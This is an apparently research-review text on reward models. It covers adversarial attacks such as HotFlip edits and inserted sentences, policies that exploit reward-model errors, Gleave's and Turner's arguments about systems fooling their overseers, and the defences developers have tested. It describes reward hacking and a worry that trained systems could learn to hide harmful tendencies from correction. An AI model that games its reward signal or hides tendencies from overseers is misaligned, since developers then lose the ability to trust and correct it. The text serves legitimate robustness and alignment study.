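A classifier makes an error when an input crosses a boundary between labels, but a reward model has no such boundary, and whether an overrated response wins depends on the scores of the other responses. In the earlier best-of-N example, the average winning score was 2.2 among 10 candidates and 4.6 among 1,000. A poor response mistakenly scored 3 would usually win among 10 candidates but almost never among 1,000. Attack success rates for classifiers and reward models are therefore not directly comparable, even when both are percentages.

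Errors are also harder to define for preference models, because annotators often disagree. If an edit reverses a model's preference on a pair that divides annotators, the new preference may be no worse than the old one. The right answer can also change over time, unlike the correct label for a photograph of a dog. A student may want long explanations in the first week of a course and short ones by the tenth, so a correct estimate can become wrong even if the request stays the same.

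A policy can also replace its whole response, so an image classifier's accuracy under small pixel changes doesn't predict how well a reward model will hold up against a policy. Gleave wrote in 2023 that no effective defence against unrestricted inputs existed outside toy problems, and attacks on leading reward models since then suggest the problem remained.

Finally, a classifier's error usually affects one request, while a reward model's error can change how the policy answers everyone. One policy, for example, learned to answer every mathematics problem with the same empty sentence. But a policy that exploits an error also makes it visible, which can help developers. How much this helps is one of the main disagreements about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.

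### Gleave's argument: capable systems will exploit weak overseers

Gleave notes in his essay that most alignment proposals use helper systems, such as reward models or tools that look for hidden faults in a trained system, to train or check a main system. He argues that all current machine learning systems for non-trivial tasks are exploitable by default. If developers train the main system to raise a helper's score, it will tend to find inputs that fool the helper.

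The risk depends on the main system's incentive to fool a helper as well as its ability to do so. Gleave rates reinforcement learning against a reward model as high risk. He rates imitation of human demonstrations as low to medium risk because the main system gains nothing by fooling a helper, though imitation also tends to limit the system to roughly human performance. He also rates tools used only for checking as low to medium risk. They become riskier if developers adjust the training and try again whenever a system fails the check, because the system then gets several chances to pass by luck or deception.

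He uses Go to argue that greater ability doesn't remove the problem. KataGo plays far better than people when it examines about 2,000 positions before each move. An improved adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Go programs are also trained to beat opponents, so one might expect them to be unusually hard to exploit.

Gleave acknowledges that some exploits would be tolerable. In his example, a self-driving car earns 1 point for arriving and loses 10 for crashing, but it can earn 3 points for circling the block if road signs have misleading stickers on them. The passengers would be annoyed but safe. The evidence also comes mostly from systems much weaker than the ones he worries about.

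One commenter on the essay objected that developers can keep collecting human judgments while the policy trains. When the policy begins to exploit an error in the reward model, people see the bad responses and mark them down, and the reward model learns from the correction. The reward model then only has to be accurate about what the policy currently does. On this view, a less robust reward model just needs more human judgments.

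Gleave partly agreed, but he doubted that corrections would arrive fast enough. The number needed depends on how well the reward model generalises from each one. Suppose an exploit can combine any of ten features. Ten corrections might be enough if the model learns about each feature separately, but it would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if every combination had to be corrected. He also worried that after training has rewarded a harmful tendency, later corrections might teach the system to hide it. The commenter instead expected an exploited reward model to produce useless output, which companies would have a strong commercial reason to fix.

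Later experiments support Gleave's claim that training finds errors in reward models. This doesn't require a capable system, since the policy that learned the empty sentence had only 1.5 billion parameters. Gleave was also right to be cautious about DPO, as the 2024 experiments on DPO and similar methods found the same kind of over-optimisation. The commenter had suggested that DPO would remove the problem because it has no separate reward model, but Gleave suspected that the problem would merely become implicit.

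The claim that more capable systems will exploit their overseers more has weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues found about the same gap between proxy and gold scores for a large policy as for a small one. Repeated correction also stopped the Adv-RM attack, which somewhat supports the commenter's view, but those corrections came from automatic labels, so the result doesn't show whether people would keep up.

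Gleave also called for measurements of how robustness changes with scale. Howe and colleagues later made some and found that attackers kept the advantage at every model size they studied. None of these experiments tested whether a system learns to hide a harmful tendency. The failures they measured were bad answers, which are much less severe than the catastrophic outcomes in Gleave's argument.

### Turner's argument: don't build a system that searches for high grades

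Turner took a different view in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022). He considers an agent that aims for the highest grade from an evaluator of plans, and an agent that searches all possible plans for the one its utility function rates highest. Both have a reason to find plans that the evaluation overrates. Turner doubts anyone will find a grading rule that withstands such a search, so he thinks these designs are doomed. But he attributes the problem to the designs and doesn't see it as an obstacle to alignment in general.

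His alternative depends on what the agent wants. Suppose developers want an AI system to make diamonds. An agent that wants a high diamond grade would welcome a plan that tricks the grader into seeing diamonds, while an agent that wants diamonds would reject that plan because it produces none. The second agent's judgment might still be easy to fool, but the agent would have no reason to look for ways to fool itself.

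A comment under Turner's essay extends this to the choice of a search method. A sensible agent could foresee that comparing every possible plan would turn up one that fools its own evaluation, so it would choose another way to plan.

Critics replied that this moves the difficulty to giving the agent exactly the right values, because an agent that plans well in pursuit of slightly wrong ones could also do great harm. One critic wanted a direct comparison between the risk of a fooled grader and the risk of wrong values. Another pointed out that the agent would decide which plans count as tricks, so it might see a clever solution where its developers see an exploit. Critics also objected that people will probably build systems that search for good plans, because such searching is useful. Turner's side answered that developers have more to get right with a grading design, because they need both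 a sound grader and an agent properly motivated to follow it.

None of the reward model experiments compared an agent that values an outcome with one that values a grade, so they don't test Turner's proposal directly. They do support the milder point that an imperfect grader can be useful if the search is limited, since quality tended to rise before over-optimisation began.

They also give the critics more reason to ask where the values come from. A policy can pick up a reward model's faults without having a high score as its goal. Wang, Du and colleagues' policies learned to invent details or withhold answers because training had made those responses more likely. The same could happen to an agent meant to value diamonds if its training signal sometimes rewarded something else. Turner's design might keep a running agent from searching for the grader's errors, but its developers would still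 need a training signal good enough to produce the right values.

Gleave and Turner disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the discussion of his essay, Gleave wrote that he considered robustness largely intractable and was most excited about designs that could work without it. He would still use fallible helpers, but limit how hard the main system optimises against them. Turner would avoid building an agent whose aim is to satisfy a grader.

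## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Developers can change a preference model's training data, allow for the model's uncertainty, limit how hard a policy optimises against it, or get more information from the user. Defences for image classifiers often failed against attacks designed to beat them, so it matters whether anyone has tested these defences against such attacks.

### Training on altered responses

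Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared several kinds of adversarial training on reward models. They also tested retrievers and rerankers, which search engines use to find and rank passages for a query. All of these models score text, so an attacker can edit a text that should score below another until it scores higher.

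Their training adds a penalty whenever an alteration raises a response's score:

penalty = w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

Here r is the reward model's score, y′ is the altered response and w sets the strength of the penalty. If the original scores 2.0 and the altered version 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the altered version scores 1.5, there is no penalty, because a lower score may be correct for a damaged response. Paraphrase training penalises score changes in either direction.

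The researchers altered the training responses by adding typing errors and swapping words, making gradient-guided replacements with HotFlip, or inserting an unrelated sentence. They also used projected gradient descent (PGD) to shift the numbers that represent each token, and trained the model on the shifted inputs with the ordinary comparison loss. A combined version used all four methods.

The attack on the reward models used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good response and three worse ones, and edited the worse ones. At each step, the search scored 256 edited versions and continued from the best 16, for up to 512 steps, so it could score about 131,000 versions of a single response. A separate test inserted random sentences into the good responses and counted any rise in score as a failure.

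The table gives attack success rates for reward models with 3 billion parameters. The last column is average accuracy on two ordinary test sets.

| Training | Typos and swaps | HotFlip | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.3% | 63.3% |
| Typos and swaps | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.8% | 63.0% |
| HotFlip | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.0% | 63.2% |
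| HotFlip, stronger penalty | 30% | 42% | 90% | 1.0% | 62.8% |
| PGD | 89% | 93% | 98% | 2.0% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 93% | 94% | 99% | 2.2% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.6 points here, far less than it does for image classifiers. But it only partly protected the models. Word swaps chosen by a language model to fit the context still succeeded at least 90% of the time, though against the combined model they took an average of 83 steps instead of 49. Some of those successes may not be model errors, because Tamber and colleagues judged success from the scores alone, and replacing dozens of words could turn a bad answer into a better one.

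Protection against one attack often did not carry over to another. Training a reranker on inserted sentences cut failures on such sentences from 21% to 0.2%, but the HotFlip attack's success rate rose from 98% to 100%, and the attack needed fewer steps. PGD, the standard method for images, gave reward models little protection, and at its strongest setting it raised failures on inserted sentences from 2.3% to 4.0%. Training on paraphrases had helped against the fixed changes in *reWordBench*, but it gave almost no protection against an attack that searched for damaging changes.

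The size of the search also greatly affects the attack's success rate. When the search could score about 8,000 versions of each passage, the attack succeeded 72% of the time against an ordinary retriever and only 9% of the time against one trained heavily on typos. With the full search, those rates rose to nearly 100% and 78%. Testing with only the smaller search would have suggested that the defence nearly solved the problem.

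The researchers reran every search on each defended model, and HotFlip used that model's own gradients, so these attacks adapted to the defence. But the researchers did not design a new attack to target the weaknesses of the combined training.

Ordinary training on far more data may offer similar protection, but neither data nor model size is a dependable defence. Against the 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million comparisons and apparently had no adversarial training, 57% of typo attacks and 68% of HotFlip attacks succeeded, close to the combined model's result. Against the 8-billion-parameter version, trained on the same data, 84% and 88% succeeded.

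Tamber and colleagues then trained policies with 8 billion parameters against an ordinary reward model and against the combined one. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, preferred the combined model's policy in 46% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 40% to 43%, with the rest tied. The difference is statistically significant but small. The policies trained against the combined model also moved less from their starting point. This would be expected if they were exploiting fewer errors in the reward model, but a policy can also stay close because it has learned less.

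Training the 3-billion-parameter combined model took about 9 hours on four H100 chips. Testing one such model against the full HotFlip search took 24 hours on a single chip, or about two-thirds of the chip time used for training.

### Generating mistakes to train on

Editing existing responses will miss a reward model's errors on responses of a different kind. Adv-RM's retraining addressed this by having a language model write new responses that two reward models scored very differently. REFORM, described in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), needs only one reward model.

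REFORM finds good responses with wrongly low scores by using a language model trained on the human preferences. At each position, it takes the most likely next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. The response should still be good, because every token comes from a model that writes good responses. REFORM finds bad responses with wrongly high scores by using a language model trained on flipped preferences and picking tokens that raise the score.

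Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, because they expected those pairs to influence it most. They added up to two new pairs for each, which enlarged the training set by 10%. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

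The repaired models lost less accuracy on average when the researchers padded responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but did slightly worse when the researchers capitalised harmful words. These changes are fixed, so the result is weak evidence of how the repaired models would perform against an attacker who searches for their remaining errors. The labels on the new pairs depend on which language model wrote the response. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that developers could have people check these labels, which would add a labelling cost.

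In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) keep the attack running throughout the training of a reward model that scores each step of a solution. A generator rewrites a correct step of a mathematics solution, and the reward model labels the new step correct or incorrect. An automatic check against the reference solution determines whether the step is actually wrong. The generator gets 1 point if the step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model gains a point for a right label and loses one for a wrong one.

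Training alternates between the generator and the reward model, with five updates each. Half of the solution steps the reward model trains on are correct, and the rest are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that it can still recognise older kinds of error. In one problem about dice, the generator first miscounted the odd faces and later took a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one.

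The researchers used the finished reward model to guide four language models on five sets of mathematics problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier reward model, but the average gain calculated from their results table is about 2.3 points.

The method did better as a training target. Gemma 3 12B solved 76.8% of one set of problems before training, 83.0% after training against the best earlier reward model and 86.8% after training against the new one. This contrasts with the policy that learned to answer every problem with an empty sentence, but the comparison is loose because Gemma could already solve most of these problems, which gave training plenty of correct solutions to reinforce.

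The reward model still missed some errors, particularly theorems applied where their conditions don't hold. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced such errors, which would mean that the reward model learned to catch only the kinds of errors the generator produced. A larger generator helped more than a larger reward model, which is consistent with this explanation. The method requires training a second model of similar size, but the finished reward model is no slower to use. The main tests measured ordinary problem-solving and agreement with human labels, not resistance to a new attacker.

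### Ensembles and shared errors

A developer can also train several reward models and trust a score only when they agree. The simplest cautious rule is to use the lowest score. If five models give a piece of gibberish 6, 1, 0, 2 and 1, it receives a 0. But if they give it 6, 5.8, 6.1, 5.9 and 6, it still receives 5.8, and the ensemble doesn't help.

How much averaging helps depends on how closely the errors are related. If each of n models has errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, then

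variance of the average error = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Using five models with unrelated errors reduces the typical error by 55%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the typical error falls by only 8%, and even an unlimited number of models could reduce it by only 11%.

Two studies from 2023 tested this on language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues measured quality with a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had. They scored each response by either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement among its models. Both rules nearly eliminated over-optimisation when the ensemble picked the best of many responses. In reinforcement learning, they reduced it, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented it.

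Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They compared ensembles of separately pretrained reward models with ensembles that shared pretraining and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Separate pretraining worked better, but with both kinds, policies still learned to produce responses that every member overrated. Reward models built from the same pretrained model start with the same representation, and even separately pretrained ones learn from the same human comparisons. If the annotators tended to choose longer answers, every member will tend to favour them too.

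Averaging an ensemble of reward models can't remove a bias that all its members share, and Fein and colleagues found that length bias was still a problem in leading reward models in 2026. An ensemble drawn from different model families might catch more errors, because the Qwen and Llama reward models that Wang, Du and colleagues compared had different faults. But that study trained policies against each reward model separately, so it didn't test an ensemble. Disagreement between members would still mainly help with extreme cases, as it did in the Adv-RM study.

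An ensemble of five takes roughly five times as much compute to train and run as a single model. Sharing most of the network between members reduces this, but makes them more likely to make the same errors. Cautious scoring also penalises good responses that are unusual. Both 2023 studies trained the policy directly on the ensemble's combined score, so they tested the defence against an optimiser that could exploit it.

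### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

Most developers who train a policy against a reward model also penalise it for moving away from the original policy:

training target = r(x, y) − λ · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

As in the DPO formula, the logarithm compares the response's probability under the current policy π with its probability under the original policy π₀. The average of this logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

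The best policy for this target multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original policy would write a piece of gibberish once in a million responses, and the reward model scores it 5 and everything else 0. With λ = 0.5, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the gibberish makes up about 2% of the trained policy's responses. With λ = 0.25, the multiplier is about 485 million and the share is 99.8%. A developer would need some idea of the reward model's largest errors to choose λ safely.

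The penalty also doesn't distinguish overrated responses from excellent ones. If the response in the example deserved its score of 5, a λ of 0.5 would still hold it to 2%. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early, and did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance from the original.

The penalty also does little about faults that the original policy already has, because a policy can make a common fault more common while barely changing. Wang, Du and colleagues used such a penalty when they trained their Qwen policy against the Qwen reward model, yet the policy invented details even more often afterwards.

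The policies trained by Tamber and colleagues improved less under a stronger penalty. Their judge rated each pair of responses on a scale from −2 to 2. With the ordinary reward model, doubling λ from 0.01 to 0.02 reduced the policy's average advantage over the untrained model from 0.29 to 0.21. With the combined reward model, the advantage fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. Because the weaker penalty gave better results in both cases, training had probably not yet reached the point where quality falls. These runs were therefore a fairly mild test of whether adversarial training prevents over-optimisation.

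The penalty limits only the policy the developer trains, so it has no effect on an outside attacker who submits text directly to the reward model.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

The defences so far try to make the score more reliable or limit its use. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead proposes that a system should treat its stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than take it literally. A designer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind and adjusts it until the system behaves well in them, so the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but weak evidence about anything else.

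The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they test:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

V measures how well the resulting behaviour scores on the true reward in the test environment. The formula is the noisy-rationality formula again, applied to the choice of a reward instead of an action. The system then uses Bayes' rule to work out which true rewards are plausible.

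Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in a town with roads and grass, and writes a reward with a penalty of 1 per metre of road and 3 per metre of grass. The robot later meets wet cement, which has no penalty because the designer didn't include it. One route has 10 metres of road and 5 of cement, and the other has 20 metres of road. If the robot takes the reward literally, the penalties are 10 and 20, so it chooses the first route and drives through the cement.

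But the test town had no cement, so the designer would have written the same reward whether the true penalty for cement was 0 or 100 per metre. If the robot considers both possible, the total penalty for the cement route could be 10 or 510, so a cautious robot takes the road, where the penalty is 20.

If the cement turns out to be dry, the robot has wasted 10 units, and a system that avoids everything unfamiliar could become useless in a new place. Applying Bayes' rule exactly also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to consider every reward the designer might have written and work out the behaviour each would produce. Practical versions therefore use approximations. The original experiments had no attacker and used small simulated worlds in which lava appeared only after the designer had set the reward. Someone who knew about the defence could probably stop such a robot by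 surrounding it with harmless but unfamiliar objects.

### Asking the user

A system that is unsure what a person wants can also ask. Suppose a request has two possible readings, and a wrong guess causes the user 10 units of trouble while answering a question causes 1. If the likelier reading has a probability of 70%, guessing causes 3 units of trouble on average, so the system should ask. At 95%, the average falls to 0.5 and the system should guess. This calculation relies on well-calibrated probabilities, which intent models often lack on unfamiliar requests.

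Language models rarely ask what the user means when a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Without supporting documents, the models asked a clarifying question on between 0.2% and 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. With relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt, this fell to between 0% and 2.4%, even though a passage about one version of *Annie* doesn't show which version the user meant.

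When asked directly whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 55% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that the models detect ambiguity but don't show it, and they suggest that training rewards confident answers. That conclusion is only partly convincing, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4.1 recognised 75.5% of ambiguous questions but only 48.2% of clear ones, an average of 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Without the passages, no model did noticeably better.

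The prompts also included an instruction to answer the question, which may have made the models less likely to ask. The models were GPT-4.1 and others of similar age or older, so newer ones may behave differently.

Making models ask more clarifying questions would not be enough. Claude Haiku, the model that asked most often, did so on 4.9% of ambiguous questions and 5.4% of clear ones, so it did not ask more often when clarification was needed. A chatbot that asks about out-of-scope requests also has to detect them first, just like one that rejects them.

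Asking a follow-up question mainly protects honest users from misunderstandings. Someone who disguises a harmful request can also lie in their answer. If an attacker is altering a person's brain signals, that person would have to answer through the same signals. Su and Cardie did not test their models against attackers.

### Answering several readings at once

A model can avoid the extra exchange by listing the plausible readings of a request with an answer to each. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to do this. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", it should give one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers.

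The training reward depends on whether the question is ambiguous. For an ambiguous question, the reward is the share of valid answers that the model lists. If it lists one of two valid answers, the reward is 0.5, regardless of what else it lists. For a clear question, the reward is the share of listed answers that are correct, so a correct answer with one unnecessary alternative also gets 0.5. Developers need only the valid answers for training, not written explanations of each reading, and they can collect those answers from annotators who disagree.

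The table compares the trained model with the same model given only instructions to list the readings.

| Measure | Instructions only | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, ambiguous: found every valid answer | 45.5% | 61.0% |
| Conversation, clear: share of listed answers that were right | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Database, ambiguous: found every valid answer | 3.8% | 74.1% |
| Database, clear: share of listed answers that were right | 18.8% | 74.7% |

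On database questions, the trained model found far more of the valid readings and listed far fewer wrong ones. In conversation, it found more of the valid readings, but about three-fifths of the answers it gave to clear questions were still wrong or unnecessary. The difference may come from the reward. A program can check whether a database query returns the right result, while the conversational training scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one.

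The training carried over fairly well to an unfamiliar set of databases, where the model found every valid answer to 49% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same training data. Human judges found that about nine in ten of the interpretations the model stated matched the answers it gave with them, so a user could usually tell which answer to pick.

Saparina and Lapata report that their model, which lists the possible readings of a question, gave conversational answers closer to the correct ones than those of an earlier system that asks clarifying questions, with a similarity of 83.0 compared with 75.1. The two systems use different underlying language models, so the gap may not come from listing rather than asking. Listing saves the user a reply but gives them more to read, and Saparina and Lapata suggest that asking may be better when a question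 has more than about five readings.

They argue that giving extra readings is safer than silently guessing wrong. That is reasonable when the output is information, but an assistant can't carry out two conflicting bank transfers and let the customer choose afterwards. It would have to show the options before acting, which amounts to asking the customer what they meant. The main experiments also used naturally ambiguous questions, so they don't show what happens when someone words a request to make the model include a harmful reading in its list.
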